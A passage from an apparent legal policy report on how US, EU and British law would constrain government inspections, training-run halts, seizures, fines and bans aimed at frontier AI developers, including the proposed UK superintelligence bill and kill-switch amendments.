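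If the inspector had arrived on day 40, with the run already past the limit, the government would rely on *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981). The case concerned a statute that let federal inspectors immediately halt coal mining that put the public in imminent danger. A lower court had objected to the lack of a prior hearing, partly because inspectors had issued some orders by mistake. The Supreme Court upheld the power. The statute defined the danger, and a mine operator could ask for temporary relief, get an answer within five days and then go to court. The mistaken orders did not make the procedure invalid, because the Court's test was whether the procedure was capable of being fair.

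Courts have allowed officials to seize diseased food without a hearing, and Mark and Scher expected them to allow emergency action against AI too, since misaligned AI would be far more dangerous. But a judge would ask how likely the harm is and how soon it might happen. Inspectors can test whether meat is rotten, whereas crossing a compute threshold doesn't prove that anyone is in immediate danger. The government would have a stronger case if tests of the partly trained model had shown that it was highly skilled at cyberattacks.

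If the government suspends someone without a prior hearing, it must hold one soon afterwards. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court reviewed New York's 15-day suspension of a racehorse trainer whose horse had failed a drug test. The Court accepted the suspension without a prior hearing but ruled for the trainer, because he might have served all 15 days before the state heard his case. If Congress copied the British suspension notice, which has no appeal and no maximum length, it would have to add a prompt hearing.

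The regulator could also ask a federal judge for a temporary restraining order. A judge can grant one without hearing the developer if the government shows specific facts pointing to immediate and irreparable harm. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it. This might take a few hours longer than an order from the regulator, but a neutral decision-maker would review the government's suspicion before training is halted.

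The government must usually hold a hearing before it takes away a licence. *Bell v. Burson* (1971) concerned a Georgia law that suspended the licences of uninsured drivers after an accident unless they posted security for the damage. Bell risked losing his licence after a girl rode her bicycle into his car. The Supreme Court held that Georgia had to decide whether there was a reasonable possibility that he was liable before suspending it. Mark and Scher concluded that an AI company could demand a similar hearing on whether it was at fault, except in an emergency.

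They also recommended licences that lapse unless renewed, so that no developer acquires an indefinite entitlement. However, under the Administrative Procedure Act, a licence for a continuing activity stays in force while the agency considers a timely renewal application. Congress would have to exempt AI licences from this rule for the recommendation to take full effect.

A developer whose training run is halted might complain that a rival is allowed to do the same thing. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from one homeowner before connecting her water, but only 15 feet from her neighbours. The Court let her claim proceed because she alleged that the difference was irrational. Mark and Scher thought such claims by AI companies would rarely succeed, but advised regulators to document the evidence behind each refusal or halt. They also saw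 no fundamental right to technological innovation, so a ban would face only rational basis review, leaving free speech arguments aside.

### Seizing the chips and the model

Officials would normally need a warrant to seize property as evidence or for forfeiture, which transfers ownership to the government because of a crime. Due process may also require a hearing before the seizure, depending partly on whether the owner could hide or move the property in the meantime. In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974), the Supreme Court let officials seize a yacht without notice because it could have sailed away. In *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993), the Court required notice and a hearing before the government seized a house, which could not be moved.

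Model weights are more like the yacht, because an engineer can copy them and delete the original. But ten thousand chips are heavy, wired into a building and hard to move overnight, so officials could seal the racks and hold a hearing before removing anything. Officials should also lock the model away rather than destroy it, because a court can't restore a deleted model and there is little harm it can do while locked away.

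A company that had leased out its yacht forfeited it after police found marijuana on board, even though the company knew nothing about the drugs. The Constitution therefore gives little protection to a compute provider whose customer breaks the law. The Civil Asset Forfeiture Reform Act of 2000 gives more. Under the act, owners can keep their property if they prove that they didn't know about the crime, or that they did what they reasonably could to stop it once they found out. The act would apply to forfeitures under a new AI law unless Congress excluded them.

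Forfeiture cases are slow. The 2000 act generally gives the government 60 days to notify the owner of a seizure, and 90 more to start a case after the owner files a claim. At $720,000 a day, 150 days of lost rent comes to $108 million. In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), about seized cars, the Court held that due process requires a timely forfeiture hearing but not a separate early hearing on whether the government may keep the property in the meantime. An innocent provider would have to rely on a section of the act that lets judges release property early if the seizure would stop a business from functioning.

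### Defining the offence

A criminal law is void for vagueness if ordinary people can't work out what it forbids, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it arbitrarily. A limit of 10^25 operations avoids most of this problem if Congress also defines how to count them. A developer that uses 9.9 × 10^24 operations in its main run and 3 × 10^23 in later fine-tuning has used 1.02 × 10^25 in total, but it has committed a crime only if fine-tuning counts toward the limit.

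Congress must also decide when the crime begins. If it bans only completed runs above the limit, the developer in the example commits no crime until day 29. To let officials act on day 20, the law should also forbid starting a run that the developer intends to take over the limit. If the regulator lowers the limit halfway through a lawful run, it can order the developer to stop. But the constitutional ban on retroactive criminal laws prevents prosecution for operations already completed.

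Bans on superintelligence are much harder to apply. Sanders and Casar refer to human performance across "a broad range" of tasks without saying how many tasks that means or which humans set the standard. Their other definition and the one in the British draft depend on what a system could do to humanity or to a government. An engineer may not know whether a model meets any of these definitions until after training it.

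In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down longer sentences for people with previous convictions for crimes that posed "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and estimate how dangerous it was. The Court added that it didn't doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did. A superintelligence prosecution would fall between the two, because the jury would consider a real model but have to estimate what it could do to a government in circumstances nobody has observed.

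Courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation, because companies can hire lawyers and ask the agency what a rule means (*Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside*, 1982). xAI's vagueness claim against California's training-data law failed at the first stage of the case, along with its other claims. Courts would review a law more strictly for vagueness if it could put an engineer in prison for 20 years.

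*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, raises a more practical objection to these definitions. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. If a ban covers only AI that could lead to human extinction, the lawyer argued, nobody can prove a violation until it is too late to enforce the ban. Corporate lawyers would also look for loopholes, as they do in tax law, and a ban that companies can mostly avoid would not protect against extinction. The post recommends strict liability, which requires no proof of intent or carelessness, and precise limits like those in nuclear agreements, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium.

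The replies raised several objections:

- Many proposals already limit compute or chips. One would forbid owning more than eight of the most advanced chips. The lawyer accepted that the original claim had been too broad.
- Nobody knows where the danger begins, so the law should start with a broad definition and narrow it later. Waiting for a perfect one may leave too little time to pass it.
- Precise rules can miss their purpose. The American ban on assault weapons listed particular models and features, but equally powerful hunting rifles stayed legal.
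- Japan's tax authority does well with deliberately unclear lines, according to a commenter who works in Tokyo. It publishes detailed guidance but still penalises companies that exploit loopholes in bad faith.

The third objection is a serious problem for compute thresholds because they become less useful as training methods improve. The lawyer also distrusted compute caps, expecting companies to find ways around them, and preferred limits on capabilities such as autonomous replication or systematic deception. But capability limits need their own definitions and tests. The nuclear examples are measured quantities, so they are closer to a count of operations than to a judgment about deception.

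The Japanese approach would be hard to combine with American prison sentences, because courts convict people for violating the text of a law, not its spirit, but it could work for civil orders. Congress could make it a crime to knowingly exceed a numerical limit without a licence, and use the broader definition only to decide when the regulator may review or halt a run. Congress could also let a developer describe a planned run in advance and get a binding answer on whether it is legal.

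### Recklessness and presumptions

Strict liability is also easier to defend for fines than for prison. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the problem. He was fined $250. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), a man faced up to ten years in prison for having an unregistered rifle that could fire automatically, and the Court required proof that he knew it could. Congress can drop that requirement with clear wording, but judges won't readily assume it meant to imprison engineers for an honest miscalculation.

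Clause 8 of ControlAI's British draft shows how hard the alternatives are to draft. Under the clause, people act with reckless disregard if there was a substantial risk that their work could develop a superintelligence, or help to, and they didn't consider that risk as carefully as a reasonable expert would have. American courts usually call a person reckless only for consciously ignoring a risk. Clause 8 also covers an engineer who never thought about the risk, which an American lawyer would call negligence. Congress may punish negligence, but a life sentence for it would be extraordinary.

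The clause then makes substantial risk and recklessness easier to prove. The court presumes a substantial risk if the work led to a "material improvement" in one of the listed dangerous skills, meaning an increase that a person with relevant expertise would consider meaningful. Guilt could therefore depend on which expert the jury believes. A company's failure to take the prescribed precautions is enough to establish recklessness if the failure is connected to the risk and there is no evidence to the contrary.

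In the United States, prosecutors must prove every element of a crime beyond a reasonable doubt (*In re Winship*, 1970). In *Carella v. California* (1989), the trial judge had told the jury that the law presumed embezzlement if a renter kept a car more than five days after the contract ended. The Supreme Court held that this instruction relieved the prosecution of its burden. Clause 8's first presumption has the same defect. Congress could instead tell juries that they may infer a substantial risk from a dangerous improvement, if the inference is rational. Or it could make the improvement itself the crime, so that no presumption is needed.

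Clause 22 of the draft has a related problem. To use its defense, individuals must show that they didn't intend to take part in a violation, couldn't reasonably have known about it, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. American law can require a defendant to prove a separate excuse (*Patterson v. New York*, 1977), but the prosecution must prove intention where it is part of the crime.

### Fines and the right to a jury

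Regulators often prefer fines to prosecutions because they can impose fines without going to court. The U.S. Supreme Court limited this power in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had penalised a fund manager for fraud in its own hearings, and the Court held that he was entitled to a jury. The Seventh Amendment preserves juries for the kinds of case that historically went to courts of law, and a penalty meant to punish is a typical remedy of those courts. An order to stop training is more like an injunction, which judges have always issued without juries.

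The Court returned to the question on 4 June 2026. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million, and Verizon about $47 million, for failing to protect data on their customers' locations. Both paid and then argued that they should have had a jury. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026), eight of the nine justices ruled against them. (The statute calls these fines "forfeitures", but they have nothing to do with seizing property.)

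The reason was that an FCC order doesn't oblige anyone to pay. If a company doesn't pay, the Justice Department has five years to sue, and a jury considers the case as if the FCC had never found any facts. In the meantime, the FCC can't seize assets, charge interest or penalise the company for not paying. The SEC, by contrast, could enforce its penalties immediately, for example by taking money from people's wages. Justice Thomas agreed about the Seventh Amendment but would have refunded the money, because the companies had paid believing they had to.

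Congress could use the FCC model for AI. The regulator would investigate, notify the developer, read its reply and propose a fine, and the case would go to a jury only if the developer refused to pay. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) suggests copying the features the Court relied on, including the rule that an agency may not use an unpaid order against the company in other matters. An AI regulator therefore shouldn't refuse a training licence because of an unpaid fine, but it could consider the conduct behind the fine if the developer had a chance to dispute the facts again.

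The drawback is that companies now know they can wait for the Justice Department to sue. The Congressional Research Service expects more of them to wait, which would make agencies more dependent on the department. If the president opposed the ban, the department might never sue. Congress could avoid this dependence by letting the AI regulator bring its own cases.

The regulator might argue that it doesn't need a jury. The Court has long recognised an exception for "public rights", such as immigration and customs, and in *Atlas Roofing Co. v. OSHRC* (1977) it let an agency fine employers for breaking new workplace safety rules. A training cap has no obvious equivalent in the common law, whereas the securities fraud in *Jarkesy* closely resembles ordinary fraud. But the Court warned judges in that case to treat the exception with care, so Congress would be taking an unnecessary risk by relying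 on it.

In *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court held that the jury must find the facts that raise the maximum criminal fine. Southern Union, a gas company, had stored mercury without a permit, and the maximum fine was $50,000 for each day. A judge calculated a maximum of $38.1 million from 762 days of violation, although the jury hadn't decided how many days there were. If the developer in the example kept training to day 87, prosecutors would have to prove to the jury all 58 days above the limit.

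### The "corporate death penalty"

The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish particular people without a trial. Congress therefore can't pass a statute that names a company and takes away its authorization and AI assets, the harshest penalty that Sanders and Casar propose. The government would need a conviction, or at least a full hearing before it revoked the company's licence.

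The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines, including forfeitures meant as punishment. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a man had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it. The money was lawfully his, and the maximum fine under the sentencing guidelines was $5,000. The Supreme Court held that taking all of it would be "grossly disproportional" to the offence. The Court has not decided whether the clause protects companies. If it does, forfeiture of every chip and model might be proportionate for a developer that secretly built a banned system, but would be unlikely to be proportionate for one that forgot to include fine-tuning in its compute total.

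Such a penalty should also wait until the appeals are over. A jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 of obstructing an investigation into Enron, and the firm had to stop auditing public companies. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, because the judge hadn't properly told the jury that it had to find conscious wrongdoing. By then almost nothing was left of the firm. A court could suspend an AI company's training and lock up its models during an appeal, which would protect the public without making a mistake permanent.

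### Compensation for a pause or ban

A company that has broken no rules might lose a great deal of money if Congress bans its business, and could claim that the ban is a taking. The oldest precedent favours the government. Peter Mugler owned a brewery in Kansas when the state outlawed making beer, and the building lost most of its value. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that the state owed him nothing, because it was stopping a harmful use of property rather than taking the property for itself. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the Court let Los Angeles ban brickmaking in one area, although the owner said his land would fall in value from about $800,000 to $60,000.

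An even closer case arose in wartime, when the government ordered gold mines to close in 1942 so that miners and equipment could go to more useful work. The owners sued for compensation and lost in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), because the government had neither occupied nor used the mines.

Modern courts would probably apply the *Penn Central* balancing test. A ban on runs above 10^25 operations would leave the chips usable for smaller runs, scientific computing and answering users' queries. If the ban cut the rental price from $3 to $2 per chip-hour, the owner of 10,000 fully rented chips would lose about $88 million a year, but that is only a third of the rental income. Companies that bought chips after the superintelligence bills appeared would also have trouble arguing that they didn't expect a ban.

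A developer might have a better claim for a finished model that it is barred from using or selling, since a model has few other uses. But the rule that a total loss of value is automatically a taking might not help. *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) established that rule in a case about land, and the Court remarked that owners of other kinds of property should expect that new regulation might make their property worthless. The result would be different if the government kept the model or the chips for its own use, because that would be an ordinary seizure of property.

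A temporary pause is usually easier to defend than a permanent ban. Planners around Lake Tahoe stopped nearly all building on sensitive land for 32 months while they wrote new rules. Landowners argued that they had lost all use of their property during that time. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that such a moratorium is not automatically a taking and that the *Penn Central* test applies. It added that moratoriums lasting more than a year may deserve special scepticism.

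The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill has no end date. If it had lasted only six months, a developer would have little chance of compensation. After four years, with the new AI department still half-staffed, the developer could argue that the government was no longer planning and had in effect imposed a permanent ban. It would have to bring that claim in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally can't lift the pause.

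## What limits do European and British law set?

European and British law would probably let a government inspect frontier developers and halt their training runs, as long as a court can properly review what officials did. The European Union (EU) can already demand information about large models, test them and order them off the market, but its AI law doesn't let it raid their developers. The British draft has bigger problems, because it puts few limits on inspections and suspension notices and would let prosecutors use answers that inspectors forced people to give.

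### One test for most rights

The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 countries, including the United Kingdom. People who lose in their national courts can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights covers similar ground, but it binds only EU institutions and member states when they apply EU law. It is no longer part of British law.

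An American judge usually decides first what kind of right is at stake, and this determines the level of scrutiny. European judges apply proportionality to most rights. They ask whether an interference with a right is suitable, necessary and not excessive for its aim. The UK Supreme Court divided the test into four questions in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013):

- Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right?
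- Is the measure rationally connected to the aim?
- Could a less intrusive measure have worked without an unacceptable loss of effectiveness?
- Does the measure strike a fair balance between the person's rights and the public interest?

A developer challenging a cap of 10^25 operations could therefore rely on its property rights in its chips to make the government explain the number, without first proving that training is speech. But European judges review some measures more closely than others, and they give governments considerable discretion on economic policy and national security.

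When Britain banned most handguns after the 1996 school shooting in Dunblane, the government paid gun dealers for their stock but not for the business they would lose. The Strasbourg court gave Britain room to do this when it rejected a dealer's complaint in *Ian Edgar (Liverpool) Ltd v. United Kingdom* (2000). An AI company seeking compensation for lost future profits would face the same difficulty.

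### Offices and servers

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, the home and correspondence. Officials may interfere with these only if the law allows it and the interference is necessary for an aim such as national security or preventing crime.

*Niemietz v. Germany* (1992) concerned German investigators who searched a lawyer's office to find out who wrote an insulting letter to a judge. The European Court of Human Rights held that Article 8 can cover offices, partly because people can't always separate their work from their private lives. It found a violation because the warrant was too broad and the search intruded on client confidentiality. But it added that governments may have more freedom to enter business premises than homes.

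Companies have this protection too. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), French officials investigating price-fixing had raided 56 companies without a judge's permission and taken several thousand documents. The court found a violation because officials alone could decide the number, length and scope of inspections.

A judge doesn't always have to approve an inspection beforehand. In *Delta Pekárny v. Czech Republic* (2014), competition officials inspected a bakery company without a warrant and then fined it for not cooperating. Czech courts reviewed the fine but didn't properly examine whether the inspection was necessary or whether its length and scope were justified. The Strasbourg court held that without prior approval, the company needed an effective review of those questions afterwards.

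The court was more favourable to officials in *Bernh Larsen Holding v. Norway* (2013), where tax inspectors, without a judge's approval, demanded a copy of a server that three companies shared. The court found no violation, partly because the companies had plenty of warning and could complain, and the copy stayed sealed until an authority decided their complaint. Inspectors at a data centre with many customers could likewise copy a shared server and keep the copy sealed until any complaints are decided.

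But *Italgomme Pneumatici v. Italy* (2025) shows that an inspection isn't lawful just because it is routine. Italian tax officials had broad powers to enter business premises and copy records. The court found a violation because the law didn't sufficiently limit the officials' discretion and companies had no effective way to get an inspection reviewed. A law that lets inspectors check AI companies without suspicion therefore needs to specify the purpose and limits of inspections.

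### What the EU can do to AI developers

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. A developer that books 10,000 chips for 29 days usually knows before the run starts that it will reach the threshold. The British draft has no such duty to notify.

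Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on these models:

| Article | Power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | The request must state its purpose and what the Commission wants |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access to source code if needed | Only if the documents aren't enough to check compliance, or to investigate systemic risk |
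| 93 | Require compliance or risk reduction, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The Commission may require risk reduction only after an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater | The Commission must first send its preliminary findings and let the developer reply |

For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion.

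None of these articles lets officials enter a developer's premises, with or without warning, and Article 93 does not mention stopping a training run. The act generally exempts development work before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear how far the Commission could intervene during a run. National authorities can carry out unannounced inspections under a separate EU product safety regulation, but these are for checking products on the market, including AI systems.

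TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by a software executive, cites Article 55, on developers' safety duties, to argue that the EU chose continuous testing over a "red button". Article 93 is closer to a red button than the piece suggests, although it provides for removing a model from the market rather than switching it off everywhere.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the Commission has used these powers, because the act doesn't require it to announce its requests for information. Courts have not had time to settle the limits of the powers. Some cases may have to wait until August 2027, because developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until then to comply.

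A developer could challenge the Commission in the EU's courts under several Charter rights. Article 7 protects companies' premises and communications, so a demand for source code must be proportionate. Article 17 protects property, including intellectual property. Under Article 13, scientific research shall be "free of constraint". But the Charter forbids the reproductive cloning of human beings, and governments can restrict research if the restrictions are proportionate.

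Article 16, the freedom to conduct a business, is a fairly weak protection for developers, though it sounds like the most useful one. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), a broadcaster with exclusive Austrian rights to Europa League football had to let a rival show short clips in its news, and could charge only the extra cost of providing access. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the rule and said governments may interfere with business freedom in many ways for the public good.

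### Competition raids as a model

The EU has long experience of surprise inspections in competition cases. Under Regulation 1/2003, Commission officials can enter a company's premises, copy its records, ask for explanations and seal rooms. They need a judge's permission to enter a private home. To enter a business, they need it only if the company resists and national law requires a warrant for police help. In that case, the judge may check that the use of force isn't arbitrary or excessive, but only the EU courts can decide, afterwards, whether the inspection was necessary.

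The European Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its turnover for refusing an inspection. In 2008 it fined the energy company E.ON €38 million because a seal that inspectors had put on a door appeared to have been broken overnight. E.ON suggested that a cleaning product might have damaged the seal, but it lost in court. Inspectors could use similar seals on racks of AI chips.

Judicial review can constrain inspectors even when it comes after the inspection. In *Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could inspect the German railway company without a warrant, because EU judges could later examine both the law and the facts. But the Commission had told its inspectors beforehand about a second suspicion, which the inspection order didn't mention. They found documents about it, and the Commission ordered two more inspections. The court annulled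 both orders. An inspector sent to count AI chips would likewise have to avoid searching for evidence of something else.

British competition law distinguishes between inspecting business premises and searching them by force, which the superintelligence draft does not. Officials can enter business premises and demand documents without a warrant, but they must usually give two working days' notice unless they suspect the occupier. To force entry and search, they need a warrant from a judge.

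### Compelled answers

In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that a trial was unfair because prosecutors used answers the defendant had been legally required to give. Ernest Saunders was chief executive of the brewer Guinness when government inspectors investigated its takeover of another company, and the law required him to answer their questions. Prosecutors later spent three days reading his answers to the jury.

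The ruling left officials free to use material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as documents they obtain with a warrant. Usage logs and model weights should fall into this category, but an engineer's explanation of why she restarted a run would not.

EU law gives companies less protection against self-incrimination than people. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission can make a company supply facts and documents, even incriminating ones, but can't make it admit that it broke the law. The Commission could therefore require a developer to say how many operations it used, but not whether it had deliberately concealed a run.

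Individuals can refuse to answer more questions than companies can. The Italian financial regulator Consob suspected a man of insider dealing and fined him €50,000 after he delayed a hearing and then declined to answer questions. In *DB v Consob* (2021), the Court of Justice held that a person may stay silent if the answers could expose him to a criminal penalty, or to an administrative penalty that is criminal in nature, but may not refuse to attend a hearing or keep postponing it.

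Clause 25 of the ControlAI draft lets inspectors demand explanations, and anyone who refuses without a reasonable excuse could face two years in prison. Clause 37 then lets officials use what they learn to prosecute offences under the act, the most serious of which carry life imprisonment. Using compelled answers this way repeats the problem in *Saunders*. A judge could exclude the answers at trial, or accept fear of self-incrimination as a reasonable excuse, but the draft should not rely on that. After *Saunders*, Parliament amended a series of statutes to stop prosecutors from using most compelled answers against the person who gave them, and the same amendment would work here.

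The government might still require a company to name whoever started a run. In *O'Halloran and Francis v. United Kingdom* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights let Britain make car owners say who was driving when a camera caught their car speeding. The court reasoned that the question was narrow and that people who keep cars accept that the law regulates them. But the ruling may not extend to an offence that carries a life sentence, because speeding is much less serious and the penalty for refusing to answer was only a modest fine.

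### The inspections in clause 25

An inspector acting under clause 25 could enter a data centre without a judge's approval before or after the visit. The government would argue in defence that inspectors can't enter homes, must come at a reasonable time and must have regard to minimising disruption. It could also argue that Parliament chose these powers to protect national security.

That might be enough for a routine check of chips and registers, but it is much less likely to be enough when the Home Secretary suspects a serious crime. Police searching the same building for evidence of that crime would normally need a magistrate's warrant, and clause 25 would let officials avoid asking for one. The inspector could also copy any document or data found there, including the files of customers whom nobody suspects.

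Judicial review would fill part of the gap. In this procedure, the High Court decides whether officials acted lawfully, and it is available even if a statute provides no appeal. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, which lets people enforce Convention rights in British courts, the judge would also ask whether the inspection was proportionate. The court could declare the inspection unlawful and order officials to return or destroy their copies.

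The government would say that this is the review missing in *Delta Pekárny*. That argument is reasonable, but the review's effectiveness would depend on the records available to the judge. The draft requires the Home Secretary to authorise inspections, but it doesn't require a written authorisation that gives reasons or sets limits. A judge might have little to examine beyond an explanation written after the company sued.

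Britain already has a better procedure for secret surveillance. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister issues a warrant and a judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, must approve it. In an urgent case the minister can act first, but the commissioner must review the decision within three working days. Clause 25 could require the same approval for inspections based on suspicion, which would hardly slow an investigation of a 29-day run. For routine visits, a written authorisation stating the purpose and scope and a procedure for sealing disputed files would probably be enough.

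Legally privileged documents also need firmer protection. The draft requires inspectors only to "have regard" to the need to protect them. British courts generally refuse to read vague words as overriding legal privilege, so the government would lose little by expressly excluding these documents.

### Suspension notices

The *Bank Mellat* case is a close precedent for a challenge to a suspension notice. In 2009 the Treasury ordered British financial firms to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, because of fears about Iran's nuclear programme. A majority of the Supreme Court overturned the order because the Treasury hadn't explained why it singled out this bank when other Iranian banks posed a similar problem, and hadn't given the bank a chance to respond first.

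A developer could make both complaints if the Home Secretary stopped its run without notice and let a rival's continue. The government could reply that it had no time to consult. That would be convincing if the model was close to a dangerous capability, but not if the developer's chip bookings showed that the run had two months to go.

Article 6 of the Convention entitles people to a fair hearing before an independent court when officials decide their civil rights. The Home Secretary isn't independent, so judicial review would have to make up for that. Whether it can depends on the kind of question being decided. In *Bryan v. United Kingdom* (1995), a council ordered a man to demolish two buildings, and a planning inspector rejected his appeal. The Strasbourg court accepted limited review of the inspector's decision by the High Court because planning decisions need specialist judgment. In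 *Tsfayo v. United Kingdom* (2006), a local board disbelieved a woman's reasons for claiming housing benefit late. The Strasbourg court found limited review insufficient there because the board had decided a simple question of fact.

A suspension notice can involve both specialist judgments, such as whether a model creates a material risk of superintelligence, and questions of fact, such as whether the company ran a particular job on a given day. Judicial review is poorly suited to questions of fact because judges seldom hear witnesses or find facts afresh. An appeal to a specialist tribunal would fix this. The tribunal should be able to lift a notice within days, because at the earlier figure of $720,000 a day for idle chips, a two-month wait would cost about $43 million.

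Parliament could also apply the draft's rules for emergency directions, including the six-month limit, to suspension notices. That would remove most of the remaining risk without weakening the government's power to act quickly.

### If the statute itself breaches the Convention

A British court can't strike down an Act of Parliament, so a company could win its case and still have to obey the Act. Under the Human Rights Act, judges first try to interpret the statute in a way that respects Convention rights. They could probably read a proportionality requirement into the power to issue suspension notices, but they probably couldn't create a warrant system for clause 25, because that would amount to writing legislation.

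If a senior court can't interpret a statute in a way that fits the Convention, it can declare the statute incompatible. The declaration doesn't suspend the law, but it puts pressure on Parliament to change it. In the 2004 Belmarsh case, Britain's highest court declared that the indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects without trial was incompatible. The government kept the suspects in detention for about three more months while Parliament passed a replacement law.

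Courts would seldom need to go that far here. Under clause 25, the Home Secretary "may" authorise an inspection, and a minister with a choice must use it compatibly with the Convention. A judge could therefore overturn one inspection and leave the clause in force. Judges can also quash most regulations, such as the training precautions that the Home Secretary would prescribe under clause 13.

No court is likely to consider the bill soon. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* said the bill's second reading, the first full debate, was set for 13 November 2026, but that the bill was unlikely to go much further.

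### The emergency shutdown power

Alex Sobel's other proposal would have let ministers shut down a data centre, or only an AI system used there, in an emergency. UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026) defines an emergency as a case where the minister reasonably believes that an AI system has helped compromise a computer network and that this poses a catastrophic risk. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days. Data centres would have had to install shutdown equipment and hold regular exercises.

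To be covered by the proposed power, an AI system must already be available to many people in the UK or to essential services, so a model still in training wouldn't qualify. Officials could close a data centre used for training if it broke the rules on equipment and exercises, but that has little to do with how dangerous the model is. The wording therefore mostly doesn't support the claim by ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, reported in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*, that the power would also help if somebody was developing superintelligence on British soil.

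The amendment has better safeguards than the draft bill, though they are uneven. When officials act against a data centre for breaking those rules, its operator can go to the High Court, which could cancel the measures or order compensation. The amendment doesn't provide the same route for challenging the emergency shutdown itself, so an operator would have to seek judicial review. A court would also ask whether switching off one AI system would have been enough, particularly if hospitals used the same data centre.

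The Commons didn't add the clause when it debated the bill on 16 June. In September, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the House of Lords, and the government rejected it on the 11th. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK wouldn't stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. That is a good objection to relying on the power alone, but not to letting ministers stop an attack coming from a British data centre.

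The government then proposed a narrower clause of its own on 19 October, with detailed regulations to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their models, and that Parliament would have little time to examine it. Miller, in *Cyber security*, described the clause that MPs debated as a power to gather information after an incident caused by "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When asked for an example, the minister said he might have to provide one in writing. A clause that vague could face the same problem under Article 8 as the Italian tax inspections, unless the regulations clearly define when officials may use it.

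## What do the proposed bans on human cloning show?

Congress debated bans on human cloning for more than ten years and never passed one. Few members wanted to allow cloned children, but Congress couldn't agree about cloning embryos for medical research. The legal arguments from that debate mostly help a government that wants to ban large AI training runs, because courts have refused to recognise a fundamental right to carry out experiments. The practical record is less useful, because it is hard to say how much laws against cloning achieved. Nobody is known to have cloned a person, but the technique was difficult and few people wanted to use it.

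### Dolly and the bills that followed

To clone a mammal, scientists remove an egg cell's nucleus, which contains nearly all of its DNA, and replace it with the nucleus of an adult's cell. If the egg starts dividing, it becomes an embryo with almost the same genes as the adult. Reproductive cloning means placing that embryo in a womb to produce a child. Research cloning means taking stem cells from the embryo, which destroys it. Stem cells can develop into other types of tissue, and scientists hoped to treat diseases with them.

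In February 1997, researchers in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. President Clinton soon barred federal funding for cloning people and asked the National Bioethics Advisory Commission (NBAC) for advice. NBAC's *Legal and Policy Considerations*, a chapter of its 1997 report, concluded that cloning would expose a child to unacceptable risks and that this alone justified a ban. Andrews (1998) pointed out in *Is There a Right to Clone?* that Dolly was the only survivor of 277 attempts. The commission proposed a ban of three to five years, after which Congress would reconsider it.

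The New Atlantis' *The Threat of Human Cloning* (2015), a report that calls for a complete ban, describes the federal bills. The main ones up to 2003 were:

| Sponsor and year | What the bill banned | Main penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehlers, 1997 | Using a human body cell to produce a clone | Civil penalty of up to $5,000 | No vote |
| Campbell, 1998 | Both kinds of cloning | Civil penalty of up to $5,000 | No vote |
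| Feinstein, 1998 | Placing a cloned embryo in a womb, for ten years | $1 million fine | No vote |
| Weldon, 2001 | Both kinds of cloning | Ten years in prison | Passed the House 265–162, no Senate vote |
| Weldon, 2003 | Both kinds of cloning | Ten years in prison | Passed the House, no Senate vote |

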